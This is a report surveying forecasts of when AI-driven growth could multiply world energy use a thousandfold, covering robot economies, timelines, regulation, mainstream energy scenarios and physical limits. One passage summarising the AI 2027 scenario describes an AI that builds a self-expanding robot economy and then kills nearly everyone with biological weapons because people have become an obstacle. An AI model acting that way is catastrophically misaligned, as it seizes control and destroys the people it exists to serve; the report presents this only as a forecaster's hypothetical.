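### How far the growth could go, and how likely Shulman thinks it is

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at a rate of about 2 × 10^17 watts. Shulman supposes that civilisation might use 5% or 10% as much power, which is 525 to 1,050 times the present 19 TW. This is close to Habryka's thousandfold threshold. It would provide more than a million watts for each person now alive. Shulman calculates that a million watts could run 50,000 artificial minds as efficient as a human brain, or 10,000 robots that use as much power as a human body. Civilisation could reach the threshold without the far greater energy available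 in space.

Little of this depends on AI being much cleverer than people. Wiblin suggested that extra intelligence might bring steeply diminishing returns. Even a far more intelligent mind might be little better at forecasting events decades ahead, because the world is so chaotic. Shulman agreed that this is true of some tasks, such as local weather forecasting, where exponentially more computing extends forecasts by only a few days. But he said his argument requires only AI as good as the best human professionals, in very large numbers. Japan produces far more than Singapore because it has many more people, and a larger population of machines would produce more for the same reason. His version of the fast view is therefore easier to defend than one that relies on superintelligent inventions, at least until it reaches the one-month doubling time, which requires substantially better technology.

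Wiblin also asked why decades of better computers had not already accelerated economic growth. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks, so the remaining tasks limited the gains. Each doubling of computing raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. The amount of computing was also small, and even ten million H100s a year would add only about one artificial brain for every 800 human ones. He expects the return on extra computing to rise as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

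Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a transition broadly like this was "more likely than not" to happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years (by about 2044). That allows for human-level AI to arrive much later than Kokotajlo expects, though the two agree more closely about what follows it.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several colleagues set out the fast view as a dated scenario in *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated by about 2029, according to a summary by Scott Alexander, one of the writers, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario follows the course of events the team considered most likely, but their median dates for AGI were somewhat later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note.

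In the AI 2027 team's scenario, superintelligence comes before the factories. Alexander explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Shortages, such as a lack of computing power, can slow AI research, while construction times and regulations can slow automation of the economy. If both kinds of obstacle are severe, AI and industry improve each other gradually over decades. The team disputes that the shortages are that severe, because cleverer researchers get more out of the same computers. In their scenario, AI becomes superintelligent inside a few data centres before it tackles construction times and regulations.

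The robot economy appears in the scenario's darker ending. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more manufacturing capacity. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones would double in about a year on their own, and trade with the ordinary economy lets them grow faster. By early 2030 they have filled large parts of the ocean, and factories and solar panels then spread over prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle.

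*AI 2027* gives no figure for energy use, but its doubling time for 2028 is far too slow to produce a thousandfold rise by 2031. If the zones started at 0.1% of world energy use and doubled once a year, they would take about twenty years to produce that rise. To do it by 2031, they would have to start doubling every month or two very soon after 2028. Kokotajlo expects the doubling time to fall in this way. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that robots would design and build better robots, and he put the upper limit on speed at a doubling every few weeks, as with grass, or possibly every few hours, as with algae.

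The team based the scenario's starting pace on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and bomber output rose by orders of magnitude. They guessed that superintelligent managers could do something similar about five times faster. Kokotajlo defended the guess by arguing that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, human ability has not reached a natural limit, and a superintelligence should beat Musk by at least as much. This argument supports expecting better management, but it gives little reason to think that concrete will set or silicon crystals will grow five times faster.

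Kokotajlo and Lifland also compare a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes in total. Judging by its floor area and the weight of the Empire State Building, they think the plant weighs well under a million tonnes, so it produces more than its own weight in complicated machinery every year. However, much of the cars' weight arrives at the plant as finished steel, glass and components, so the calculation leaves out the mines, mills and suppliers that a self-copying industry would also have to reproduce.

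Robot production is now far below the scenario's million a month. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average, and that it cannot grow much faster until new factories open. For humanoid robots, the tightest limit is the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, which caps production at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the current number. The scenario's 12 million robots a year is 24 times that cap, although it includes mining machines, vehicles and other robots that may not need the same parts. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond to demand. These figures don't rule out the scenario, but its first year would depend heavily on people building new supply chains at unprecedented speed.

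### An AI without hands

Kokotajlo and Shulman both say that a superintelligent AI would begin by using human workers to build things, in reply to the common objection that a program in a data centre has no hands. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company with superintelligent AI would pay millions of people to work in its factories and on its construction sites. Many would have no experience, but an AI could watch through a worker's phone, explain where each part goes, and correct mistakes as they happened. In the scenario, people who have lost office jobs take this work for very high pay, and some wear glasses that display the AI's instructions.

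The company would next make robots, initially in car factories it had bought or hired, since cars and robots need similar materials and components. Kokotajlo expects only some of the robots to look human. The rest would be machine tools, vehicles and equipment for mining and construction, chosen because together they can build more factories. A superintelligence would direct the robots, so they would not need much intelligence themselves.

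This answers the simple form of the objection. People already build everything in the economy, and many of them will follow a machine's instructions for good wages. But human workers can only start the process, because their number is nearly fixed and better management might multiply their output several times, not a thousand times. Most of the doublings therefore depend on robots that can do nearly every physical job, including repairing one another. Kokotajlo argues that such robots must be possible because human bodies do the same work, and that superintelligent designers would develop them quickly, though no existing example supports the second claim.

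Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that he had looked into several proposed mineral shortages and that none came close to changing his conclusion, though he could not remember which minerals they were. He thinks the wartime comparison already accounts for shortages and regulations, because wartime factories faced them too.

### Why governments might let it happen

Rich countries often block the construction of houses and power stations, and they could block the growth of a robot economy too. Shulman thinks the incentives to allow it would be much stronger than in earlier cases. Many countries restricted nuclear power, but it offered only modestly cheaper electricity, and civilian reactors didn't decide the Cold War. The major powers all either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's, and he expects the incentives to build a robot economy to be closer to those. If one country's industry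 doubled twelve times in a year, it would end the year 4,096 times larger, and a rival that started a year late might be helpless.

It would also take only a few willing governments. Shulman's example is the United Arab Emirates, which has already attracted business by making construction easy. If such a country could raise its income a hundredfold by admitting robot factories, he thinks it would, and that others would feel pressure to follow.

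Kokotajlo does not think maximum speed is inevitable. Even people who favour rapid growth might prefer to double the economy every year instead of every month, to leave time for elections and negotiations. A thousandfold rise would then take ten years instead of ten months. But such a slowdown would need the great powers to agree and to check on one another, whereas a single country could restrict nuclear power by itself. He hopes for such an agreement but does not expect one.

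### How Kokotajlo's dates have moved

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. He also switched from forecasting AGI to forecasting a narrower milestone that his organisation, the AI Futures Project, calls an automated coder. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | Median date |
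|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| Early 2025 | AGI | about 2027 |
| While writing *AI 2027* | AGI | 2028 |
| Later in 2025 | AGI | 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |

The delay in 2025 came mainly from a revised forecasting model. Kokotajlo also cited an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI help while believing that it had sped them up. The 2026 shift to earlier dates came from faster progress in coding than the team had expected, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, instead of every 5.5. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men's medians for AI that matches top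 experts at virtually all intellectual tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

By August 2026 their timelines had shortened slightly again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in their scenario. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that separate estimates based on task length, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up of human programmers gave him nearly the same date. The three estimates are not fully independent, because he chose the inputs to each. The team also acknowledges that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

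The August update also clarifies that the forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. A reader who expects such action should expect later dates, even if the team is right about the technology.

Neither update includes a new forecast for energy use. If Kokotajlo had moved AGI to 2029 and kept the later intervals in his sequence the same, the thousandfold rise would have moved from 2031 to about 2033 (this report's calculation). His 2026 revisions suggest an earlier date than he would have given at the end of 2025. But the evidence behind those revisions concerns software, so it bears on when the sequence might begin and hardly at all on how quickly factories and power plants could then copy themselves.

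## The view that it will take many decades or centuries

Erdil thinks such growth is possible, though his 2023 median for the thousandfold rise was 2177. By 2025, he expected AI to eventually make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mostly about how long AI will take to replace human workers and how much to trust an argument whose conclusion is so far outside past experience.

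### Erdil's reasons for expecting a long wait

In the 2023 dialogue by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, Erdil said that someone could tell a compelling story either for or against a thousandfold rise in energy use within ten or twenty years. He found it hard to judge between them, so he changes his view only partly in response to any one argument. He compared this to fractional Kelly betting, in which a gambler bets less than his own estimate of the odds would justify because the market's estimate may be more accurate.

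Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on compute-based models, which estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that can do human work and when developers will be able to afford it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think such a model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of that, he said, he would more or less share Cotra's forecast of 13 years for remote jobs. If the models were wrong, he saw no other clear path to such AI and assumed the long delays that are normal for a technology nobody has a concrete plan to build. His 20% chance of a wait longer than 175 years presumably comes almost entirely from that second case, which would mean he gave about a 40% chance of so long a wait if the models were wrong.

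Cotra thought 50% was too low. The idea that AI improves with more computation covers many possible routes, from language-model agents to simulated evolution, and she thought the few people who had forecast AI's progress at all well had relied on it. Erdil answered that he might be missing something, as he had before. He once treated the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence as a solid upper limit on what AI would need. Later he noticed that the estimate left out a selection effect: intelligent observers always find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, however unlikely success was. The correction was too small to matter, but he had trusted the limit before he knew that.

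Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil treats it as a multiplier, so it can add decades to a long forecast. Kokotajlo thinks it applies to forecasts that imagine a series of steps, not to those that extend a steady trend, such as the growth of computing power.

Kokotajlo's distinction counts against his own energy forecast, which depends on a series of steps, any of which could take longer than he expects. But tripling the four years he allows after AI can do remote jobs would delay his date only to 2039. Erdil's date of 2177 also requires AI to arrive much later or growth to be much slower.

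### What a median of 2177 implies

Erdil's date requires energy use to grow by an average of 4.6% a year, and if faster growth starts late, the rate after that must be higher. Suppose energy use grows at 2% a year until 2063, the median date he gave in 2023 for the automation of remote jobs. It will then have risen 2.2-fold, and the remaining 450-fold rise by 2177 would require growth of 5.5% a year, a doubling every 13 years. That would be a larger departure from past growth than 4.6% a year.

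Late AI cannot fully explain the date. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to replace people would not arrive until after about 2100. By the definition of a median, he also gave a one-in-two chance that energy use would not have risen a thousandfold by 2177. Even if every case of late AI is also a case of late energy growth, that leaves

1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

So Erdil put at least a one-in-six chance on a future in which AI can do nearly all remote work by about 2100 but energy use is still below the threshold more than 75 years later. The dialogue covers the possible causes only briefly. Erdil mentioned regulation, cautious or badly coordinated companies, and investors who fail to finance the largest projects. He thought the chance that such factors would keep economic growth from accelerating even tenfold was well below 50%, but not negligible.

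### His 2023 forecasts against events

In Erdil's median scenario for the following ten years, developers would keep enlarging their training runs until they ran short of supplies, and software progress would then slow too. AI would become a valuable industry, much like today's technology industry, and might speed up economic growth a little. Events have since surpassed the two predictions that were specific enough to check.

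Erdil thought a single AI company might have revenue of about $30 billion a year by 2033. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) put its rival Anthropic's above $65 billion. Annualised revenue multiplies a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than the revenue actually earned over the past year. Even so, revenue reached the level Erdil described about seven years early. He also thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in about five years. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, less than two years after his forecast.

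Erdil had already admitted in March 2025 that he had been too pessimistic about both. He said this on a podcast with his Epoch AI colleague Matthew Barnett, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). He considered revenue much more informative, because it measures whether AI does work that people will pay for. He had expected revenue growth to slow as the companies got larger, but it had hardly slowed. This was the main reason he cut his median for remote jobs.

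The progress in mathematics changed his view much less. Few people earn a living as mathematicians, and he thinks research depends on so many other inputs that automating one of them would not transform the economy. He also relies on a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers. AI needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting software improvements, to get from the level of an average club chess player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so evolution cannot have selected strongly for skill at chess, as it did for abilities that nearly everyone shares, such as handling objects and adapting plans when circumstances change. As Erdil and Barnett agreed, those shared abilities should be harder for AI to match, and most jobs depend on them. Erdil called this a tendency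 with exceptions.

If he is right, the argument applies to energy even more than to office work, because someone has to assemble, install and repair the equipment.

Erdil's evidence that AI lacked the ordinary abilities has held up less well. In early 2025 he pointed to Anthropic's Claude, which spent days stuck in a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red* although it could have told a human player how to get out. He saw no clear trend towards competence at long, practical tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In comments on the dialogue, Kokotajlo put the figure at 40 minutes and thought that AI might be able to do a full day's work within about four years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the best model's figure at 16 hours or more, and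 METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. These are largely software tasks with a clear test of success, so the result does not settle whether AI can do most jobs. But it concerns the kind of ability that Erdil said mattered, so it is harder for him to discount than a mathematics medal.

World energy use rose by 5.6% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Energy Institute. It would have risen by 14% at the average pace that Erdil's median implies. This does not show that he was right, since Kokotajlo also expected no surge this early. AI revenue is also not much of a guide to energy use so far, because the two companies' combined sales are about 0.1% of world output.

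Barnett also objected that if new evidence always shortens a forecaster's timelines, the forecaster should anticipate this and shorten them further now. Erdil replied that he had not revised his forecasts often enough to show a bias. But before he studied AI, he might have put 30% annual economic growth some 200 years away, so both large revisions he described went in the same direction.

### Late AI followed by fast growth

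Erdil set out a fuller position in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He appeared alongside Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil said that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045, and Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. Only weeks before, Erdil had told Barnett that he expected to wait about 30 years, or until about 2055. Because his two answers were a decade apart, he probably wasn't firmly committed to either.

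Besiroglu argued for a long wait by counting the major abilities that AI had gained. Over about ten years, developers had increased the computation in their largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and AI had mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning, roughly one major ability every three years. It still needed several more, perhaps including staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently. But he thought developers could add only three or four more orders of magnitude before computing took up a sizeable share of world output. The count is rough because nobody knows how many abilities are missing or whether they will arrive one at a time.

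Both men nevertheless expected explosive growth of more than 30% a year once AI could replace workers, with the economy eventually doubling every year or two. Like Shulman, Erdil thinks the supply of human labour limits growth today. China grew by about 10% a year while it accumulated machines and buildings, but its workforce grew far less. AI would allow workers and equipment to multiply together.

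Erdil expects the growth to be spread more widely than Shulman does. Patel suggested that AI might build a city of robot factories in a desert, as large as the manufacturing centre of Shenzhen, and leave the rest of the world much as it was. Erdil thought a city would be too small, since chipmaking alone draws materials and components from all over the world. He also expected AI to keep learning from use throughout the economy, as chatbots now learn from their users' ratings. He said a self-sufficient industry could be smaller than the whole world economy, but that cutting it off from the rest would be inefficient.

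His later views imply that energy use would reach a thousand times its 2023 level much earlier than 2177. He told Barnett that world or US economic growth would first stay above 5% in about 35 years, or around 2060. If energy use grows at 2% a year until then and afterwards doubles every one or two years, along with the economy, it would need nine more doublings and would reach that level between about 2069 and 2078. Erdil has not given this forecast himself. Growth might take decades to build up from 5%, and energy use might lag behind output. But the calculation gives a date about a century earlier than 2177, so the 2177 figure may no longer reflect his view.

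### The argument from past growth

A simpler argument for a late date relies on the history of energy use. The commenter who put the chance of a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years below 0.1% pointed out that energy use had risen only about tenfold in the past century and had never doubled in less than about 18 years. He thought AI might build more power plants at once than people do, but would probably not finish each one much faster.

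The historical record alone is too short to justify a probability as low as the commenter's 0.1%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* periods without it, the chance in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). There have been eleven 20-year periods since 1800, which gives 1/13, or about 8%. Counting all 600 such periods since farming began gives about 0.17%, which is still above 0.1%. But the rule ignores how extreme the event would be, and energy use has at most roughly doubled in any 20-year period, far short of a thousandfold rise. The main disagreement is about whether the causes of growth will stay the same. If they do, even 0.1% may be too high.

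Construction times also do not establish that a thousandfold increase in energy supply would take many decades or centuries. If each round of building takes five years, ten years allow two rounds, each of which would have to multiply supply about 32-fold. Twenty years allow four rounds, each multiplying it about 5.6-fold. Both programmes would be enormous, but they would be limited more by the capacity to build many plants at once than by the time each plant takes.

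Another commenter argued that building something takes time even when you know how to do it. He thought the Manhattan Project would still have taken about four years if it had started with a complete design for an atomic bomb. His estimate is too high, because the real project took about three years, from 1942 to 1945, while its scientists were still working out the design. But most of the project's money did go into the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and a cleverer designer would still have had to build those.

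Defenders of the fast view reply that the history of human industry is the wrong comparison because it includes no economy whose workers were manufactured. Even within that history, a forecaster in 1890, looking back on a doubling of energy use that had taken 90 years, could have used the same argument against a doubling in 20 years, yet one later occurred.

Erdil accepts the main point of this reply, since he also thinks growth is slow because it depends on human labour. The record is therefore good evidence about the years before machines can replace workers, but weak evidence about the years after. It is also relevant to the first stage of a robot economy, when people would still do most of the building.

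### Permits, grid connections and political refusal

Governments and neighbours can slow construction even when the technology works. In many countries a developer needs permits to build a power plant, and must then wait, often for years, while the grid operator studies its effect on the network. An AI developer needs far fewer permissions to train a better model. Permits could hold back energy use long after AI can do most jobs, which is one way the futures implied by Erdil's odds could come about.

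In 2023 Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year, though he hoped they would delay it by several. Cotra expected the delay to come from many sources. She argued that as a technology becomes important, more people gain a stake in it, companies grow cautious about their reputations, and governments add rules whether or not they fear a catastrophe. Erdil did not want to rely on any particular obstacle and thought it more likely that he was overlooking some.

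By 2025 he was more specific, telling Patel that regulation would probably be the main obstacle to fast growth, so growth rates would differ most between legal jurisdictions. But like Shulman, he thought cases such as nuclear power made the obstacle look larger than it was, because they involved much smaller gains. Besiroglu added that many Americans own houses or have retirement savings in the stock market, and would become much richer if AI spread widely. However, large gains do not guarantee consent. Cities give up a great deal of income when they block new housing, for example, because the residents who object would bear the disruption and share little of the benefit.

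How far governments would push back the date depends on whether they delay growth or cap it. Kokotajlo allows four years between the automation of remote jobs and the thousandfold rise in energy use. A five-year wait for permits would more than double that interval, but would move his date only to 2036. If governments instead held the growth of energy use to 5% a year indefinitely, a thousandfold rise would take about 140 years, however capable AI became. Political restraint can therefore produce a date as late as Erdil's if it lasts for generations.

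To prevent rapid growth for a century, regulation would also have to cover nearly every country. Suppose a group of countries that uses 1% of the world's energy lets its supply double every two years, while supply elsewhere stays constant. To reach a given multiple of the world's present energy use, the group needs 6.6 more doublings than the whole world would, which adds only about 13 years. A small group would run out of land well before reaching that level, and would need other countries' territory, the oceans or space. But Erdil expects countries to differ in how they regulate, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, and thinks the permissive ones would probably do better. On that view, regulation is more likely to affect where rapid growth begins than to prevent it for a century.

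### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Forecasts on Metaculus fall between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, although the Metaculus forecasts are not very consistent with each other. The question *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?* is about when energy use will first grow by about 30% in a single year. A rebound after a collapse would not count, because the new total has to exceed every earlier year's by 30%.

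| Question | Date of figures | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use five years after AGI | November 2025 | 28 | 422,000 TWh | – |
| First year 30% above all earlier years | December 2024 | 39 | 2082 | 2040 to 2196 |
| Energy use in 2100 | November 2024 | 15 | 1.19 million TWh | 0.31 to 3.78 million TWh |

The first figure may require very fast growth, even though it sounds modest. If AGI arrived in 2035, after a decade of 2% growth, energy use would have to grow by about 16% a year to reach 422,000 TWh five years later, in 2040. At that rate, it would double in less than five years. If AGI arrived in 2060, growth of just under 5% a year would be enough.

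The other two medians are hard to reconcile. If energy use grew by 30% a year from 2082 onwards, it would be more than a hundred times today's level in 2100 and a thousand times by about 2104. But the median for 2100 is only seven times today's level, which requires average growth of just 2.7% a year. The forecasters might expect 30% growth to last only a single year or a short period. More likely, different people answered the two questions, and nobody had to make the answers agree. Both groups were very unsure. Those forecasting when 30% growth would occur put a quarter of their probability before the end of 2040 and almost a quarter after 2200.

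Forecasts from samples of 15 to 39 volunteers deserve little weight. The volunteers chose which questions to answer, and a few newcomers with different views could move a median by decades. Many of the volunteers will not live to see the later questions settled. Metaculus faced the same problem in a tournament on measures of human progress up to 2122, including energy use per person. The tournament drew an average of 19 public forecasters per question, and Metaculus warned that accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead. It offered $16,000 in prizes for accurate forecasts one and three years ahead. For the questions about 2032, 2052 and 2122, it instead offered $4,000 for the best comments.

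## The view that energy use will level off

Even on Erdil's late date, energy use could still rise a thousandfold. Other writers expect it to level off within a few multiples of today's use, for different reasons. Some think people will eventually have all the energy they want. The physicist Tom Murphy, who writes the blog Do the Math, thinks physical limits will end growth in energy use and then in the economy too. Others think an advanced society would prefer using energy more efficiently to collecting more of it. These arguments were first made about people or aliens, and they hold up to different degrees if most users of energy are machines that can copy themselves.

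### Mainstream scenarios for 2050 and 2100

Energy agencies and companies publish scenarios for governments and investors, and none of them has energy use rising to anywhere near a large multiple of today's level. The International Energy Forum (IEF), which brings together oil-producing and oil-consuming countries, compared more than 30 scenarios from 14 sources in its *IEF Outlooks Comparison Report* (2026). Two of the scenarios in the table come from the 2025 outlook of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments. The multiples are relative to a 2024 total of about 310 million barrels of oil equivalent a day.

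| Scenario for 2050 | Million barrels of oil equivalent a day | Multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of all | about 150 | 0.5 |
| IEA, net zero emissions | 274 | 0.9 |
| Middle path through all scenarios | about 340 | 1.1 |
| IEA, current policies | 400 | 1.3 |
| Highest of all | about 470 | 1.5 |

A thousandfold rise would be about 660 times the highest of these. The fastest growth in the IEA's and OPEC's scenarios is 1.03% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take about 675 years.

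The IEA's 2026 outlook describes a similar future. According to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*, energy needs through 2050 fall in Europe, stay flat in North America and Russia, and grow much more slowly or even decline in China. But Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that electricity use grows more than three times as fast as total energy use from 2025 to 2035 if governments carry out their announced policies. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, solar output rises nearly twelvefold between 2025 and 2050, doubling about every seven years. One source can therefore grow rapidly for decades while total energy use hardly changes, because it mostly replaces other sources.

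The usual reference for 2100 is a set of five "shared socioeconomic pathways", which climate researchers developed and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses. The pathways differ in their assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. *Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)* (Kriegler et al., 2017) describes the one with the highest energy use, in which the world grows rich by burning coal, oil and gas. Energy demand as much as triples over the century. Some of that growth has already happened, so the level in 2100 is a little under three times today's. In the pathway with the lowest energy use, demand peaks after mid-century and then declines. The Metaculus median for 2100 is more than twice the top of this range.

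These scenarios are not forecasts that demand will be satisfied. As IEF explains, the most ambitious climate scenarios start from a target, such as net zero emissions in 2050, and work backwards to find a route to it, which includes falling energy use. The reference scenarios extend present trends in policy, technology and economic growth. They therefore assume that nothing like a robot economy appears, and are good evidence of what specialists expect in that case.

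The scenarios also leave much demand unmet in 2050. IEF finds that nearly 3.5 billion people in developing regions would then use only a tenth to a quarter as much energy per person as people in rich countries. That is why India and Southeast Asia lead the growth in demand in IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). If energy use levels off because people have enough, that will probably happen long after 2050.

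### When people have enough

People who expect energy use to level off point to two trends. Population growth is slowing, and the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the 2080s. Energy use per person has also stopped rising in many rich countries. In the United States it peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen by roughly a fifth, to about 9,000 watts, while incomes have more than doubled. Part of the fall came from buying goods made abroad, but a household that already has heating, cooling and a car or two also does not need twice as much of each when its income doubles.

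These figures give a rough ceiling on world energy use. If 10.3 billion people each used 9,000 watts, the world would use about 93 TW, a little under five times the present total. A thousandfold rise would require 1.8 million watts per person, about 200 times what an American uses now. It is hard to see how an ordinary household would use that much.

Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024). To study whether a future space telescope could spot solar panels on a distant planet, they needed to know how many panels a civilisation might want. They estimated that panels on about 2.4% of the Earth's land could have met all human energy needs in 2022. Kopparapu has pointed out that even 30 billion people with a high standard of living would use far less energy than the sunlight falling on the planet. The researchers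 estimated that even much larger populations would use orders of magnitude less energy than a Type I civilisation on the Kardashev scale. They suggest that aliens who keep their numbers stable might have no need to expand, which would help explain why astronomers have not found a civilisation that spans a galaxy.

The conclusion does not depend much on what counts as a high standard of living. If thirty billion people each used the present world average of 2,300 watts, total energy use would be 3.6 times today's, and at the American level it would be 14 times today's. Both are far below Sagan's Type I threshold, which is 525 times today's total.

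Copyable machines undermine this argument, because it depends on a limit on the number of users as well as on how much energy each one wants. Even if a machine never needs more than 1,000 watts, its owner can build another. Suppose a million robots use 1,000 watts each, or one gigawatt in all, and their number doubles every year. Even if each robot's energy use stayed the same, together they would use as much energy as the whole world does today after about 14 years, and a thousand times as much after 24.

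A defender of this view could answer that machines are tools, so people's wants still determine total energy use. That is reasonable as long as people remain in charge, but it allows a much higher ceiling than household appliances do. If each of 10.3 billion people had 100 robots drawing 1,000 watts each, the robots alone would use 54 times as much energy as the world uses now. Some wants also have no natural limit, as when a government that fears its neighbour's robot army wants a larger one, however large its own already is.

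### Murphy's argument that the economy must stop too

Murphy expects energy use to level off because of physical limits, not because people will stop wanting more. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* he calculated that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within about 1,400 years. Long before that, he argued, waste heat would make the Earth too hot to live on. Energy use therefore has to level off, and will have to do so in a few centuries if growth continues near the historical rate.

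Many economists accept this and reply that the economy could keep growing anyway, because people can create more value from the same energy. Murphy's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012) recounts a dinner at which he put his answer to an economist. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Energy use stops growing, while the economy continues to grow.
2. Energy then makes up a smaller and smaller share of everything people buy.
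3. People still cannot do without it, since they need energy to grow food, keep warm and move things.
4. If the share could shrink without limit, somebody could eventually buy the world's whole energy supply for a trivial sum and bring everything else to a halt.
5. Other people would pay more to prevent this, so energy's share of the economy has a floor.
6. Once the share reaches the floor, the economy can grow no further.

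To illustrate the fourth step, suppose energy makes up 8% of world output, its price stays the same, and the economy grows by 2% a year on a fixed energy supply. Energy's share of output falls to about 1% after a century and 0.003% after four centuries. After about 1,025 years, if the population stayed at today's level, one person with an average income could buy all the world's energy.

Economists reply to this step that nobody can buy an entire supply at the going price, because each purchase leaves less for everyone else, and they will outbid the buyer rather than starve. Food, for example, once made up most of what people produced. It is as necessary as ever but now takes a small share of spending in rich countries, and no billionaire has bought the whole supply.

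Murphy's last step is also mistaken. Once the dinner conversation had reached a floor of 1% for energy's share of the economy, he argued that any further growth would only raise energy prices, which would be inflation and not real growth. But inflation is a general rise in prices, and people can still get richer if only energy becomes more expensive. Say an economy produces $99 worth of other things and spends $1 on energy. If it later produces twice as many of those things from the same energy, and energy costs twice as much, energy's share is still 1%, but people have twice as much of everything else. Similarly, the supply of land in Manhattan is fixed, and its rising price has not stopped New York from growing richer.

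Murphy can still be right about where growth ends, for a reason that has little to do with prices. Economists often describe production from two inputs with the formula

*Y* = [*aX*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*E*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is output, *E* is energy and *X* stands for everything else, such as machines and skill. The constant *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of each input. The number *r*, always below 1, measures how easily other inputs can replace energy. If *E* stays fixed while *X* grows without limit, output also grows without limit when *r* is zero or more. When *r* is negative, other inputs are poor substitutes for energy, so output approaches a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*) × *E* and energy's share of the economy rises towards 100%.

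If energy is hard to replace, a fixed supply should become a larger part of the economy. A shrinking share would mean that people were finding substitutes or using energy ever more efficiently. Murphy expects efficiency to improve for a while and then reach physical limits, since boiling a litre of water takes a certain amount of heat whatever the kettle's design. He thought many devices could become only about twice as efficient. If most of what people value in future depends on such tasks, these limits would put a ceiling on economic growth. Economists can point to medical knowledge, films and software, which are worth far more than the energy used to produce them. Whether their value could keep rising for thousands of years is an open question that can't be settled by looking at the price of energy.

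If the workers are AI systems, energy becomes harder to replace, because computers run on electricity and physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step of a computation. An economy of AI workers could therefore reach Murphy's ceiling sooner than one that grew by producing things like better novels. But energy would become expensive relative to everything else as the economy approached the ceiling, which would give energy owners a strong reason to build more supply. Murphy's economic argument assumes that energy use has already stopped growing, so it can't establish the level at which it stops. Only the waste-heat argument gives a level, and it applies only to energy used on Earth.

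### Karnofsky's use of the same arithmetic

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, uses a similar calculation to argue that the future may be far stranger than a plateau. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. So each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

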